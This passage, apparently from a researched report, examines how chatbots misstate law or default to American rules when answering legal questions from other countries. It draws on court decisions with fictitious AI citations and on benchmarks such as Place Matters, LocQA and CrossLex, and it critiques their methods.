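Imported American rules are more likely to turn up where a party misstates the law without inventing a case. The Canadian legal magazine Slaw has catalogued more than 166 published Canadian decisions involving fictitious citations, and another 28 involving other misuse of AI. In one of those 28, a man relied on six sections of British Columbia's Strata Property Act, the statute on condominiums. All six sections were real, but none contained what he claimed.

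In another British Columbia case, two owners with an unapproved loft used Microsoft's Copilot in arguing that a condominium corporation could not make them remove the loft. The tribunal member found the law "very different" from Copilot's account, according to CTV News' *Court rulings referenced in B.C. condo dispute were AI-generated, do not exist*. Copilot's rule might have come from the law of another place, such as Florida, or been made up. Finding out would require comparing it with condominium law elsewhere, but the tribunal only had to decide what the law was in British Columbia.

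People also carry foreign legal ideas across borders without a chatbot. In the English case *Edmund Hodder v Peacekeepers Foundation*, decided in 2026, the defendant company promoted the view that Acts of Parliament bind only people who have consented to them. The court compared this with the arguments in a Canadian judgment from 2012, ten years before ChatGPT appeared. Users can bring such ideas to a chatbot themselves. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) found that models of the time often accepted a mistaken legal assumption in a question. Someone in Dublin who asks how to use an American doctrine may therefore get a confident answer about using it in Ireland.

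### What the records leave out

The UNSW researchers collected 520 decisions in which the official record mentions known or suspected use of generative AI. The decisions came from ten countries and territories between January 2023 and September 2025, including 319 from the United States, 87 from Australia, 57 from Canada, 31 from the United Kingdom and 3 from Ireland. These numbers depend heavily on what courts publish. Anyone can search the documents filed in American federal cases, while Australian filings are often closed and many courts there publish only selected decisions.

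The Paris-based law lecturer Damien Charlotin keeps a larger list of decisions about invented or false AI output, usually called hallucinations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put his total at 712 in late December 2025. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455 by 17 May 2026. The total doubled in less than five months, but more vigilant judges and more people reporting cases could explain part of the increase.

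Charlotin generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on false material. A case does not appear if a chatbot helped someone write a sound submission, and it may not appear if the other side spotted an error early and the party withdrew it. Nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI, so we can't use these lists to calculate an error rate or the share of AI-assisted British filings that contain American law.

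The records may also overrepresent errors that are easy to notice. Judges who have read the English guidance will be suspicious of American spelling, and an unfamiliar American case is easy to spot. An American rule presented as local law in British spelling, with no false citation, could pass unnoticed. Citing an American case in a British or Australian filing is not necessarily a mistake, because common-law courts may consider foreign decisions as persuasive authority, but it is an error to treat the case as binding or present its rule as local law.

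In *Luck v Secretary, Services Australia* (2025), the Federal Court of Australia removed the name and citation of a non-existent case from its published reasons so that AI systems would not pick them up and repeat them. Other Australian courts now often do the same. The practice is sensible, but it means researchers who rely on the published judgments cannot tell whether the invented cases looked American.

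### Nine hundred answers about three cities

An experiment can avoid these problems because the researchers choose the questions and keep every answer. For *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models about the same everyday legal problems in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They took this design from functionalism.

The researchers chose 100 posts from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum where people describe their legal troubles. There were 25 posts each on housing, employment and family, and 25 on crime and traffic. The researchers reduced each post to a sentence or two of facts and a question, and removed words that gave away the original location, such as "DMV", the name of many American vehicle-licensing offices. In one scenario, a tenant has waited 45 days for a landlord to return a security deposit and asks how long the landlord may keep it.

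In each prompt, Curran and colleagues named one of the three cities and asked for an answer, an exact reference to a supporting law, and a summary of that law. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which powered the main consumer chatbots at the time. They put every question to each model ten times and kept the reply whose exact wording occurred most often. With 100 scenarios, three cities and three models, this left 900 replies.

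Two qualified lawyers then looked up the laws and compared them with the models' summaries. They called an error minor if the summary was right in most essential respects, and major otherwise. For the deposit question in Los Angeles, one model made a minor error when it correctly gave California's 21-day limit but cited the wrong subsection. There was a major error in a reply about a defendant in Sydney who flees before the end of a criminal case. The reply stated that the court could issue an arrest warrant, but cited a section on offenders challenging the loss of their parole. To check their consistency, both lawyers marked the same set of replies, about a quarter of the total. Their agreement score was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

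The error rate, counting minor and major errors, was 45 per cent for Los Angeles, 55 per cent for London and 61 per cent for Sydney. For major errors alone, it was 24, 37 and 46 per cent. According to a statistical test, gaps this large would occur less than once in a thousand times if place made no difference. The test treats the 900 replies as independent, but the three models cited the same law for the same question about 40 per cent of the time, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

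The order of the cities also varied between models. GPT-4o made slightly more errors about London than about Sydney, 58 against 55 in 100 replies. Gemini did almost equally well on Los Angeles and London but much worse on Sydney. About a quarter of Gemini's replies for each city stated that no written law applied, and Curran and colleagues counted such replies as free of hallucination. Excluding them for all three models raises the error rates to about 50, 61 and 68 per cent, so the gap between the cities does not depend on how those replies are counted.

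These percentages measure how accurately the models described the laws they cited. The lawyers did not directly grade the advice, so a reply that gave a tenant the right deadline but cited the wrong subsection would still have counted as an error. They did check that the advice answered the question and that the summary supported the advice, and they confirmed both for all but 22 of the 900 replies.

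### Why Sydney's tenants got the worst answers

The differences between areas of law are more informative than the averages:

| Area of law | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 43% | 48% | 41% |
| Family | 43% | 55% | 56% |
| Crime and traffic | 41% | 55% | 68% |
| Housing | 55% | 61% | 79% |

On employment, the models did about as well for Sydney as for Los Angeles. For Sydney, they most often cited the Fair Work Act, a federal statute that applies throughout Australia, and 39 per cent of the replies citing it contained an error. On housing, they usually cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, and all 32 replies citing it contained an error.

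Curran and colleagues suggest that the amount of training text may explain much of this, though they did not set out to establish a cause. Earlier research found that models make more errors about things that seldom appear in their training data. California has about 39 million people and New South Wales about 8 million, so California probably has more law firms, government offices and bloggers writing about its law. People across Australia write about federal statutes. The researchers could not check this explanation directly because they had no access to the training data.

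The contrast between the two Acts is useful because the city and the models are the same. If the models tended towards American law whenever someone asked about Australia, it would be hard to explain why they did so much better on Australian employment law. The comparison is imperfect because housing, which produced the most errors in all three cities, may simply be a difficult subject. But housing errors were 24 percentage points more common for Sydney than for Los Angeles, while employment errors were slightly less common.

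Models' accuracy also varies within American law, where a lack of foreign legal text cannot explain the difference. Dahl and colleagues asked four older models direct questions about randomly chosen federal court cases. Error rates ranged from 58 per cent for ChatGPT 4 to 88 per cent for Llama 2, and the models did better on newer and better-known cases and on more prominent jurisdictions. This suggests that models would answer questions about California law more accurately than questions about New South Wales law, even if they never confused the two.

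Two features of the experiment may also have favoured Los Angeles. Californian law is unusually concentrated in a few codes for a common-law jurisdiction. The replies for Los Angeles cited 37 different laws, against 62 for Sydney and 78 for London, and the state's family, civil, labour and penal codes supplied more than half of the citations. A model that has learned a few large codes can answer many questions about California, whereas a family question in London might require any of several statutes. The scenarios also came from a forum with many American users. Removing "DMV" from a question hides its origin, but American law may still address the problem more directly.

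This doesn't rule out borrowing, because the lawyers recorded how serious each error was but not whether it matched the law of another place. A reply telling the Sydney tenant that the landlord had 21 days, as in California, would have received the same mark as one that made up a limit of 17 days. A model with little information about the New South Wales Act might well use Californian law instead, and all 32 errors could in principle have arisen that way.

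Some of the results count against the idea that the errors come from American law. The replies almost always cited a law that existed, and the laws they cited most often for London and Sydney were local ones. The typical failure was a wrong section number or a false account of what the section contained. Across the ten repetitions, replies that a model repeated word for word were much less likely to contain errors than replies that changed each time. A model that had firmly learned an American rule should give the same wrong answer each time, so errors in replies that vary suggest guessing. This is weak evidence, because two replies can state the same rule in different words.

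A direct test would compare the wrong summaries with Californian law, using the method described earlier for telling borrowing apart from ignorance. For Sydney, the test should include English law as the third system, because Australian law grew out of it and an imported rule could easily be English. Curran and colleagues promised to publish their scenarios, the models' replies and the lawyers' marks, which would be enough for a first attempt.

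The percentages are out of date because much stronger models have replaced all three that Curran and colleagues tested, and a model that can search the web may find the New South Wales Act and read the right section before it replies. In May 2026, the Workplace Relations Commission's *Guidance on the use of AI tools to prepare material for submission* (2026) still warned people bringing employment cases in Ireland that AI tools can be wrong, "especially about Irish employment and equality law". The warning is consistent with models knowing less about the law of a small country, but it does not give a current error rate, and people may be using free or outdated tools. Running the same 100 scenarios on current models would show how much of Sydney's disadvantage remains.

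## Questions that do not say which country is meant

Curran and colleagues named Los Angeles, London or Sydney in every prompt. Chatbot users often leave the place out because it is obvious to them. Someone who types "How much notice does my landlord have to give?" has one country's law in mind, and the model can ask which country, describe the law in several or assume one. If it assumes the wrong one, it makes a jurisdiction error, which can happen even when it has learned the right country's law. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) point out in *MAPLE* that a model may have learned when the school year starts in many countries and still answer "September", which is wrong in Australia.

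Two experiments from 2026 asked models questions that did not name a country and recorded which country the models assumed. Their results seem to conflict. In one, models repeatedly gave American answers in languages other than English, while in the other, American law almost disappeared from the answers when the question was in Chinese.

### Forty-four questions in twelve languages

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) introduces LocQA, a benchmark built from 44 short questions whose answers differ between countries. Some are about legal rules, such as the drinking age, the number of paid holidays and whether people may carry pepper spray. Others are about the emergency phone number, the shape of a stop sign or the longest word in the dictionary. The team, most of them at Google Research, hired 16 bilingual annotators to translate the questions into 12 languages and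 find the correct answers for the main countries where each language is spoken. This gave 49 pairings of language and country, which they call locales, and 2,156 answers. Spanish has 20 locales, including the United States, and Japanese has one.

The translators had to avoid words that would identify a country, so the language of each question was the only clue. In Hebrew, for example, they used a general word for parliament because "Knesset" would have shown that the question was about Israel. Mor-Lan and colleagues put the questions to 32 models without any instructions and let them answer freely. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then listed the answers that each reply offered as correct. It agreed with human markers on 92 per cent of a sample of 80 judgments, and a second judge, GPT-5-mini, produced almost the same American scores.

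The American score is the percentage of replies that offer the American answer as correct, minus the percentage expected from coincidence, since the American answer is sometimes right in other countries too. To calculate the coincidence percentage, Mor-Lan and colleagues work out, for each question, the fraction of the language's countries where the correct answer matches the American one, then average these fractions over all the questions. They calculate the score separately for each of the 11 languages other than English, then average the results, so that Spanish, with its 20 countries, counts no more than Japanese.

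Suppose a model answers four of the questions in German, which LocQA pairs with Germany, Austria and Switzerland:

| Question | American answer | Countries where it is also correct | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency number | 911 | 0 of 3 | 112 in Germany, 911 in the United States |
| Drinking age | 21 | 0 of 3 | 16 for beer, 18 for spirits |
| Telephone country code | +1 | 0 of 3 | +49 |
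| Shape of a stop sign | Octagon | 3 of 3 | Octagon |

The American answer is correct in all three countries for one of the four questions, so the expected share is 25 per cent. The American answer appears in two of the four replies, or 50 per cent, which gives a score of 0.25. The score would have been the same if the model had answered the first question with only "911", even though that reply would have been wrong in all three countries.

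The actual average was close to this example. Across all 32 models, the American answer appeared in 50 per cent of replies, compared with the 26 per cent expected, which gives a score of 0.24. Scores for individual models ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

### Erasure, intrusion and selection

Mor-Lan and colleagues also sorted the American answers by what else the reply contained. In 6.5 per cent of replies, the American answer replaced the local one ("erasure"). One model, asked in French when the constitution was signed, gave 17 September 1787, the date of the American constitution. In 17.5 per cent, the reply gave a correct local answer and added the American one ("intrusion"), as in a Korean reply about telephone codes that listed Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan. In 8.7 per cent, the language had several valid answers and the model gave the one that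 is also American ("selection"). A further 1.4 per cent explained the local answer by comparing it with the American one. Most of the other American answers were coincidences.

Of these, only erasure is clearly a jurisdiction error. A list that says which telephone code belongs to which country may be tedious, but it doesn't mislead anyone. Selection is harder to judge. For example, the reply "911" to a question in Spanish about the emergency number is wrong in Spain but right in Mexico and the United States. Mexico has more Spanish speakers than any other country, so this answer may come as much from Mexican text as from American text.

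A second measurement makes that more likely. Within each language, Mor-Lan and colleagues compared how often each country's answers appeared with how often they would appear if the models treated all the countries equally. Large and Western countries were overrepresented. In English, the United States appeared more often than its equal share, and Australia, New Zealand and South Africa appeared less often. In French, France was overrepresented, and Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were underrepresented. Countries with ten times as many speakers scored 0.19 higher on average, on a scale where 1 is an equal share, but population explained only about 41 per cent of the variation between countries. Someone in Haiti who asks a question in French therefore risks getting the law of France, a jurisdiction error that has nothing to do with America.

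The American score also depended a great deal on the subject:

| Subject | American answer appeared | Expected | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and country | 40.6% | 10.3% | 30.4 |
| Language | 68.8% | 45.5% | 23.3 |
| Holidays and calendar | 66.6% | 47.2% | 19.5 |
| Leisure and culture | 38.2% | 31.1% | 7.1 |
| Law | 58.9% | 53.8% | 5.2 |

The low figure for law means very little because it rests on only three questions, about jaywalking, pepper spray and paid holidays. The first two have yes-or-no answers, so the American answer is often correct by coincidence, which leaves little room for it to appear more often than expected. Several other legal rules, including the drinking age, the age for a driving licence, parental leave and compulsory schooling, are in the "state and country" group, which has the highest score. That group also includes time zones and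 electric plugs, so its average doesn't show whether models are more American about parental leave or about plugs.

A model can also get a lower American score by giving no recognisable answer. The judge found neither a valid local answer nor the American one in 18.2 per cent of replies, and the share ranged from 5 to 51 per cent across models. Models that gave a recognisable answer more often also had higher American scores. When Mor-Lan and colleagues left out the replies with neither answer, the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the exact score of any one model.

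### Instruction tuning and longer lists

Mor-Lan and colleagues compared open models before and after instruction tuning to find out where the American answers come from. A model that has had only the first stage of training may continue the text of a question without answering it, so they first gave both versions three examples of short answers that are the same everywhere: the sum of two and two, the largest ocean and the planet closest to the Sun.

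After instruction tuning, the American score was higher in every family of models, while the imbalance between countries that share a language tended to shrink. Larger models had higher American scores than smaller ones, both before and after tuning. Mor-Lan and colleagues use the term "cultural alignment tax" for the loss of local knowledge that comes with making an assistant more helpful.

The LocQA results fit the explanation that instruction tuning teaches models to list more answers. A model that replied "112" before tuning now replies that the number depends on the country and lists several. The more a model's lists grew, the more its American score tended to rise, with a correlation of 0.95. This explanation is simpler than the idea that the people who write and rate the training answers bring American assumptions with them, which Wang and Suresh mention as a possible cause of American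 defaults, especially in English.

Some of that correlation comes from how the American score is calculated, because adding another country's answer to a reply can raise the score but never lower it. A model that has learned to say "it depends where you are" will therefore look more American than one that confidently states a single local answer, even though the first model's reply would be much better for a user whose country the model has guessed wrongly.

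Mor-Lan and colleagues accept that longer lists go with the rise, but they argue that the lists are not neutral because the country models add is consistently the United States. They may well be right, but they calculated the score only for the United States, and the Korean reply about telephone codes also added Japan. Models may simply be listing large, familiar countries. Calculating the same score for Japan, Britain and Germany would show whether the United States stands out in these lists.

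### When the question names the country

Mor-Lan and colleagues also ran the questions with the country stated, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" An American answer to this version is not a guess about which country the user meant. If the model presents it as true of Mexico, the answer is a rule import, or the equivalent for a plain fact.

The more accurate a model was, the larger the share of its errors that contained the American answer. The correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.49 across all the models and 0.64 among those that got more than 70 per cent of the answers right. Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that models do not give American answers merely because they lack the local fact. If that were the reason, the American share of errors should not be larger in more accurate models.

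This would be important evidence of borrowing, but the measure is a share of errors, so it can rise while American errors become rarer. Suppose a weak model makes 40 errors, 8 of them American, and a strong one makes 10, 4 of them American. The share doubles from 20 to 40 per cent, although the number of American errors halves. The judge in this part of the experiment also recorded the American answer even when a reply mentioned it only for comparison.

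The type of question also affects how American the errors look. In a country where pepper spray is illegal, the only wrong answer is that it is legal, which is also the American answer. If the errors that strong models still make are mostly on questions like this, they will match American law even if the models don't favor it. As with the German multiple-choice test described earlier, the way to check is to compare the share of errors that match American law with the share that match some third country's law. Until someone does that, we can say only that the remaining errors of strong models lean American, for reasons that could include both a default to American law and gaps in their training on local law.

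### Sixty topics in English and Chinese

Wang and Suresh chose topics closer to what people might ask a lawyer or a public office. They wrote 60 short phrases that name no country, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and gave them to seven models in English and Mandarin Chinese. Four models come from American developers and three from Chinese ones. They tested every phrase on each model under three conditions: with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer.

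That produced 2,520 replies, and a bilingual annotator read all of them without knowing which model had written which. The annotator labelled a reply by the single jurisdiction it relied on, or as covering several jurisdictions, or as general if it named none. A second person labelled 150 of the replies again and agreed in 83 per cent of cases. The instruction to be helpful made little difference. The other two conditions, with all seven models taken together, came out like this:

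| Prompt | American law | Chinese law | Another single jurisdiction | Several | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no instruction | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| Chinese, no instruction | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| English, one answer only | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Chinese, one answer only | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

When the models could answer English questions freely, nearly half of the replies compared countries and another quarter stayed general. When the models had to give a single answer, three quarters of the replies used American law. A sixth used another jurisdiction's law, perhaps on topics such as value-added tax, which the United States does not have. In Chinese, the models answered directly under Chinese law about half the time, whether or not they had to give a single answer.

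The language of the prompt affected which country's law the models used much more than the developer's home country did. When asked in English and told to give one answer, the Chinese-developed models used American law in 81 per cent of replies, compared with 70 per cent for the American-developed models. When given the same instruction in Chinese, the American-developed models used Chinese law in 59 per cent of their 240 replies and American law in none. Wang and Suresh found the same pattern in each of the seven models.

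Chinese law is a reasonable guess for most people who write in Chinese. But it is wrong for the people Wang and Suresh are most concerned about, such as immigrants and international students, who prefer to ask in their first language about the rules of the country they live in. A tenant in San Francisco who asks about eviction in Chinese may be told about Chinese law. This is the same type of error as giving New York law to a company in Munich, except that this user needed American law.

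The prompts were also less neutral than Wang and Suresh intended. They removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies, but the English versions use the American spelling "labor" and the mainly American term "antitrust". The Chinese versions use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and one Chinese prompt asks about administrative reconsideration, a procedure that has its own statute in the People's Republic of China. A careful human reader would take these as hints about the country. Some of the apparent response to language may therefore be a sensible response to spelling and vocabulary. Testing a version with British spelling and one in traditional characters would show how much.

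Few people would type "Budget transparency and public reporting rules" into a chatbot. A bare phrase reads like an encyclopedia title, so a general overview is a natural reply. Someone who asks "Can my boss make me work on Sunday?" wants a yes or a no, so real users may get fewer general answers than this experiment suggests.

### Why American answers appear in one experiment and not the other

Mor-Lan and colleagues gave their models no instructions, so their results are best compared with replies to the Chinese prompts that had no added instruction. Only 1 per cent of those replies relied on American law. In LocQA, about a third of replies in languages other than English show erasure, intrusion or selection.

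The two teams label replies differently. If a reply in Chinese describes the minimum wage in both China and the United States, Wang and Suresh label it as covering several jurisdictions, while Mor-Lan and colleagues would count a similar reply as an American intrusion. Intrusion is by far the largest of Mor-Lan and colleagues' three groups, so most of the apparent conflict concerns replies that both teams would describe in the same way but label differently.

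The labels cannot explain the whole difference, though. Even if every Chinese reply that covered several jurisdictions included American law, at most about 13 per cent of replies would contain it, still well below the LocQA figure. American law also appeared alone less often in the Chinese experiment, in 1 per cent of replies, compared with 6.5 per cent for erasure in LocQA.

The questions probably account for some of the remainder. A model can describe unemployment insurance in general terms without naming a country, and more than a third of the Chinese replies did something like this. An emergency number can't be given in general terms, so if the country is unclear, the model has to pick a number or list several, and a list of well-known countries will usually include the United States.

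Some LocQA questions also fit American history better than other countries' history. One example is the question of when the declaration of independence was signed. Japan has no such declaration, so a model asked in Japanese must either say so, which Mor-Lan and colleagues accept as correct, or talk about another country's, and the American one is the most famous. The French reply about the constitution of 1787 may have a similar cause. The wording of these questions makes an American answer likely, even from a model that would correctly describe French employment law to someone writing in French.

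Language is the third possible explanation. Chinese text is plentiful, and most Chinese writing about law concerns China. Hebrew and Indonesian have much less text but count as much as Chinese in the LocQA average, so that average could combine a strong American default in the languages with less text and almost none in Chinese. LocQA's score for Chinese alone would be the most direct check.

An older experiment suggests that models' answers follow the language of the question in other large Asian languages as well as in Chinese. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, asked five models 70 factual questions about "your country", such as its international dialling code and the first article of its constitution. They asked in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English, and limited the length of the replies. According to human markers, the American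 model Llama 3 gave the Korean answer to 43 per cent of the questions in Korean and the American answer to 16 per cent. It gave the Chinese answer to 53 per cent of the questions in Chinese and the American answer to 16 per cent. For Japanese, the figures were 46 per cent Japanese and 21 per cent American. These models are old, and GPT-4 often replied that, as an AI, it had no country. But most of the answers followed the language of the question, as they did for Wang and Suresh.

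Kim and Kim asked for short replies, and Wang and Suresh required a single answer in one condition. Both restrictions stop a model from listing countries, and in both cases American answers to questions in Asian languages were much less common than local ones. In the single-answer condition, 10 of the 420 replies to Chinese prompts gave American law, and all 10 came from Chinese-developed models. This supports the view that instruction tuning raised the American score mainly by lengthening the lists. If tuning had made the models favor American law in every language, the effect should have been clearest when they could name only one country.

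### Real questions and default settings

The figure of 74.5 per cent for English was measured when the models were told not to compare countries or ask a question back, so it does not show how often chatbots normally apply American law to people who forget to say where they live. Without that instruction the rate was 23.6 per cent, and it may be lower still for questions that people have really asked.

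*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 3,077 English questions from people's actual conversations with chatbots. Another model was used to identify replies that assumed American laws, institutions or customs although the question gave no sign of a country. About 9 per cent of replies did so when the models could not search the web, and about 13 per cent when they could. Only 247 of the questions concerned legal matters, and many of the others, such as which foods are high in protein, have much the same answer everywhere, so the rate for legal questions alone could be considerably higher.

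Searching the web did not reduce the American default overall, even though a search could in principle find the right country's rules. One reason may be how companies set up their products. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Models are told the user is in the USA*, a developer reported that switching on web search for GPT-5.5 without stating a location added the sentence "The user is in an estimated location of United States" to the model's instructions. The model then repeated this when asked where the user was, even if it had not searched. Someone replied that the behaviour was expected and advised developers to set the location themselves.

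Chen and Koudas (2026), in *Location, Location, Generation*, found a similar default in a much larger test of 300 English questions about shops, services, prices and laws. They tested the systems that companies build into their own applications, which may behave differently from the public chatbots. When they gave OpenAI's system no location, it responded to 63 per cent of the "near me" questions by asking for a city or a ZIP code, the American name for a postcode. When it searched anyway, its sources were much more like those for American cities than those for London, Toronto, Sydney or Dublin. It ignored the country of the internet connection. Google's Gemini did the opposite, following the country of the connection and ignoring any location that the application supplied.

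That difference may help explain Ceron and colleagues' results. Searching significantly reduced the American default in only one of their three models, Gemini. Most of the team works at Bocconi University in Milan. If they ran the test from there, Gemini would have treated its user as Italian, while GPT-5.4 might have received the sentence about the United States. This is a guess, since the team may have set the locations differently.

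If the guess is right, some of the American law in these replies does not come from the training text or instruction tuning. Wang and Suresh warn that a company may add hidden instructions to its models, so they describe how the products behave without claiming to know why. A Dublin firm's chatbot for Irish employees could give them American answers because a programmer left the location blank.

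## One set of facts under Chinese, Californian and German law

Even when a user names the country, a model can still state another country's rule. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a benchmark that applies Chinese, Californian and German law to the same facts. The benchmark covers 55 legal issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. The researchers matched rules by the practical problem each one solves, as functionalists do in comparative law, and wrote seven versions of the facts for each issue. The resulting 385 sets of facts have 6,149 questions, each with a correct answer and the legal provisions that support it.

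These jurisdictions are suitable for testing whether models apply American law to other countries, because only California is American. If models do this, Californian conclusions should appear in answers about China and Germany more often than Chinese or German conclusions appear in answers about California.

### A sixteen-year-old buys a membership

Yang and colleagues illustrate the benchmark with a 16-year-old who buys an online membership. Suppose she didn't ask her parents and the company wants to be paid.

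In California the contract stands unless she cancels it. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Family Code*, a minor can make a contract in the same way as an adult but may "disaffirm" it, or cancel it because of her age, until she comes of age and for a reasonable time afterwards. This right does not cover necessities supplied to a minor whose parents or guardian cannot provide for her, but an online membership would be very unlikely to qualify as a necessity.

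In Germany, her parents decide. Under sections 107 and 108 of the Civil Code, translated in the University of Texas School of Law's *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, a contract she makes without their consent takes effect only if they approve it afterwards. If the company asks them to decide and they do not answer within two weeks, this counts as a refusal. Section 110 makes an exception if she has paid with money her parents gave her for the purpose or to spend as she liked. The European Consumer Centre Germany's *Contracts with minors* includes a sample letter for parents to dispute a bill for an internet subscription on the ground that it far exceeds the child's pocket money.

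Chinese law is very similar. Articles 19 and 145 of the *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2020) require her parents' consent or later approval, unless the purchase suits her age and intelligence or only benefits her. *China Codifies* (2019) traces the Code's structure and its concept of the "juristic act" to German law. But Article 18 treats a 16-year-old who lives mainly on her own earnings as an adult, so she could owe the money in China and still need her parents' approval in Germany.

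| | California | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the contract stands | The girl | Her parents | Her parents |
| If the parents ignore the company's request | It still stands | It fails after two weeks | It fails after 30 days |
| Main exception | Necessities | She paid with her pocket money | The purchase suits her age, or she supports herself |

If a chatbot tells a German family that the membership is valid until their daughter cancels it, it has imported the Californian rule, and the parents may pay a bill they don't owe. Advice based on the Chinese rule would be nearly right.

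The Chinese and German rules in this example are much the same, which is awkward for a benchmark that asks models to tell the systems apart. In Yang and colleagues' summary, the contract may depend on ratification by the guardian in China, and on prior consent or subsequent approval by the legal representative in Germany. A model that swapped these descriptions would still be right about both countries. The benchmark may contain few such pairs, because Yang and colleagues had a rule against questions with more than one defensible answer and wrote some of the facts specifically to make the outcomes differ. But the example shows how easily one could be included by mistake.

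### Three kinds of question

A single-jurisdiction question names China, California or Germany and offers several conclusions to choose from. A joint question covers all three, and each option is a complete set of conclusions, such as "the parents decide in China and Germany, the girl decides in California". A matching question lists individual conclusions, and the model has to assign one to each jurisdiction. Its answer counts as correct only if all three assignments are correct.

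Some wrong options reverse the outcome, some give one jurisdiction the rule of another, and others stretch a rule too far or exploit confusion over citations. In principle, then, a wrong answer can show what kind of mistake the model made.

The models also had to cite the law. Yang and colleagues scored the citations with F1, a standard measure that penalises both missing and superfluous citations. If the correct provisions are sections 107 and 108 and a model cites sections 108 and 110, half of its citations are right and it has found half of the correct provisions, so it scores 0.5. Their combined score, Grounded Joint, is the average citation score over all the questions, counting any question the model answered wrongly as zero.

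They tested 17 models without giving them any worked examples. These are the results, in per cent, for six of the larger ones:

| Model | Single jurisdiction | Joint | Matching | Combined score, average of the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 | 47.8 |
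| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 62.7 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 | 29.3 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models have learned the law of each jurisdiction but have trouble matching each conclusion to the right jurisdiction, which they call a "binding gap". They also point to weaknesses in the citations. On single-jurisdiction questions, GPT-5.6 chose the right answer almost every time, but its combined score, which also counts citations, was only 59.8. Some of that shortfall may be harmless, because a lawyer could reasonably cite section 107 where the answer key lists only section 108.

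The joint questions are easier than they look. Qwen3-8B, a small model, correctly answered 57.1 per cent of the single-jurisdiction questions about Germany but 89.2 per cent of the joint questions, which also require a conclusion under German law. It probably did this by elimination. If only one option has the right conclusion for China, a model that knows Chinese law can pick it without knowing German law. A joint score of 98 per cent is therefore weak evidence that a model knows all three laws, and part of the drop in scores from joint to matching questions comes from losing this shortcut.

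### Small models and German law

Several small models did much worse on Germany than on the other two jurisdictions, even when the question concerned only one of them:

| Model | China | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 94.8% | 89.6% | 57.1% |
| GLM-4-9B | 85.7% | 88.3% | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 98.7% | 87.0% | 66.2% |

All three come from Chinese developers, so they have probably seen a lot of Chinese text, along with the English text that every developer uses, but much less German. A small model also has less room to store what it has seen only a few times. Both problems can be overcome, since the newer Qwen3.5-9B reached 91.8 per cent on Germany.

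Some of the wrong options state another jurisdiction's rule, so what looks like a knowledge gap may partly reflect models applying the wrong jurisdiction's law. Qwen3-8B missed about 33 of the German questions, but its score doesn't show how many of those answers were Californian rules.

### Questions that three models had already passed

The way Yang and colleagues selected the questions may help explain the scores close to 100 per cent. They had Qwen3.6-Plus write the questions, then gave them to GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They kept a question only if all three models chose the same answer and cited provisions consistent with the official sources. Two people with legal training then reviewed each remaining question.

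The human review protects against legally wrong answers, but it can't restore the questions on which the three models disagreed, which were presumably the hard ones. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directly succeed two of the models that did the filtering, so it is unsurprising that they answered nearly all the remaining questions correctly.

The size of this effect in CrossLex is unknown, but *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) measures it in grammar tests. Each test item pairs an acceptable sentence with an unacceptable one, and the human judgments are public. Tang and Qu used a model to flag doubtful pairs, then tested ten other models with and without them. Removing the flagged pairs raised the average score by 5.6 percentage points, while removing the same number at random changed nothing. Many of the flagged pairs were sound, since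 native speakers agreed with the official answers and only the models found them difficult.

Tang and Qu's filter hardly changed the ranking of the models, so CrossLex may still rank them fairly, but CrossLex's absolute scores are less reliable. Its filter was also stricter, because it required three models to agree on the citations as well as the answer. GPT-5.6's single-jurisdiction score of 99.6 per cent means that it rarely fails on questions that models like it can answer.

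### Why GPT-5.6 failed whole questions at once

The same filter makes the matching scores strange. A matching question entered the benchmark only if GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed on it, yet their successors failed more than half of these questions. Both companies' models are unlikely to have become so much worse at law in a few months.

GPT-5.6's scores for each jurisdiction suggest another explanation. It assigned the right conclusion to China in 47.6 per cent of the matching questions, to California in 46.6 per cent and to Germany in 50.7 per cent. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all three right in only about 11 per cent of questions (0.476 × 0.466 × 0.507). It did so in 43.7 per cent, so nearly every time it was right about California, it was also right about the other two. Assuming the rates cover the same questions, it must also have got all three wrong in at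 least 42 per cent.

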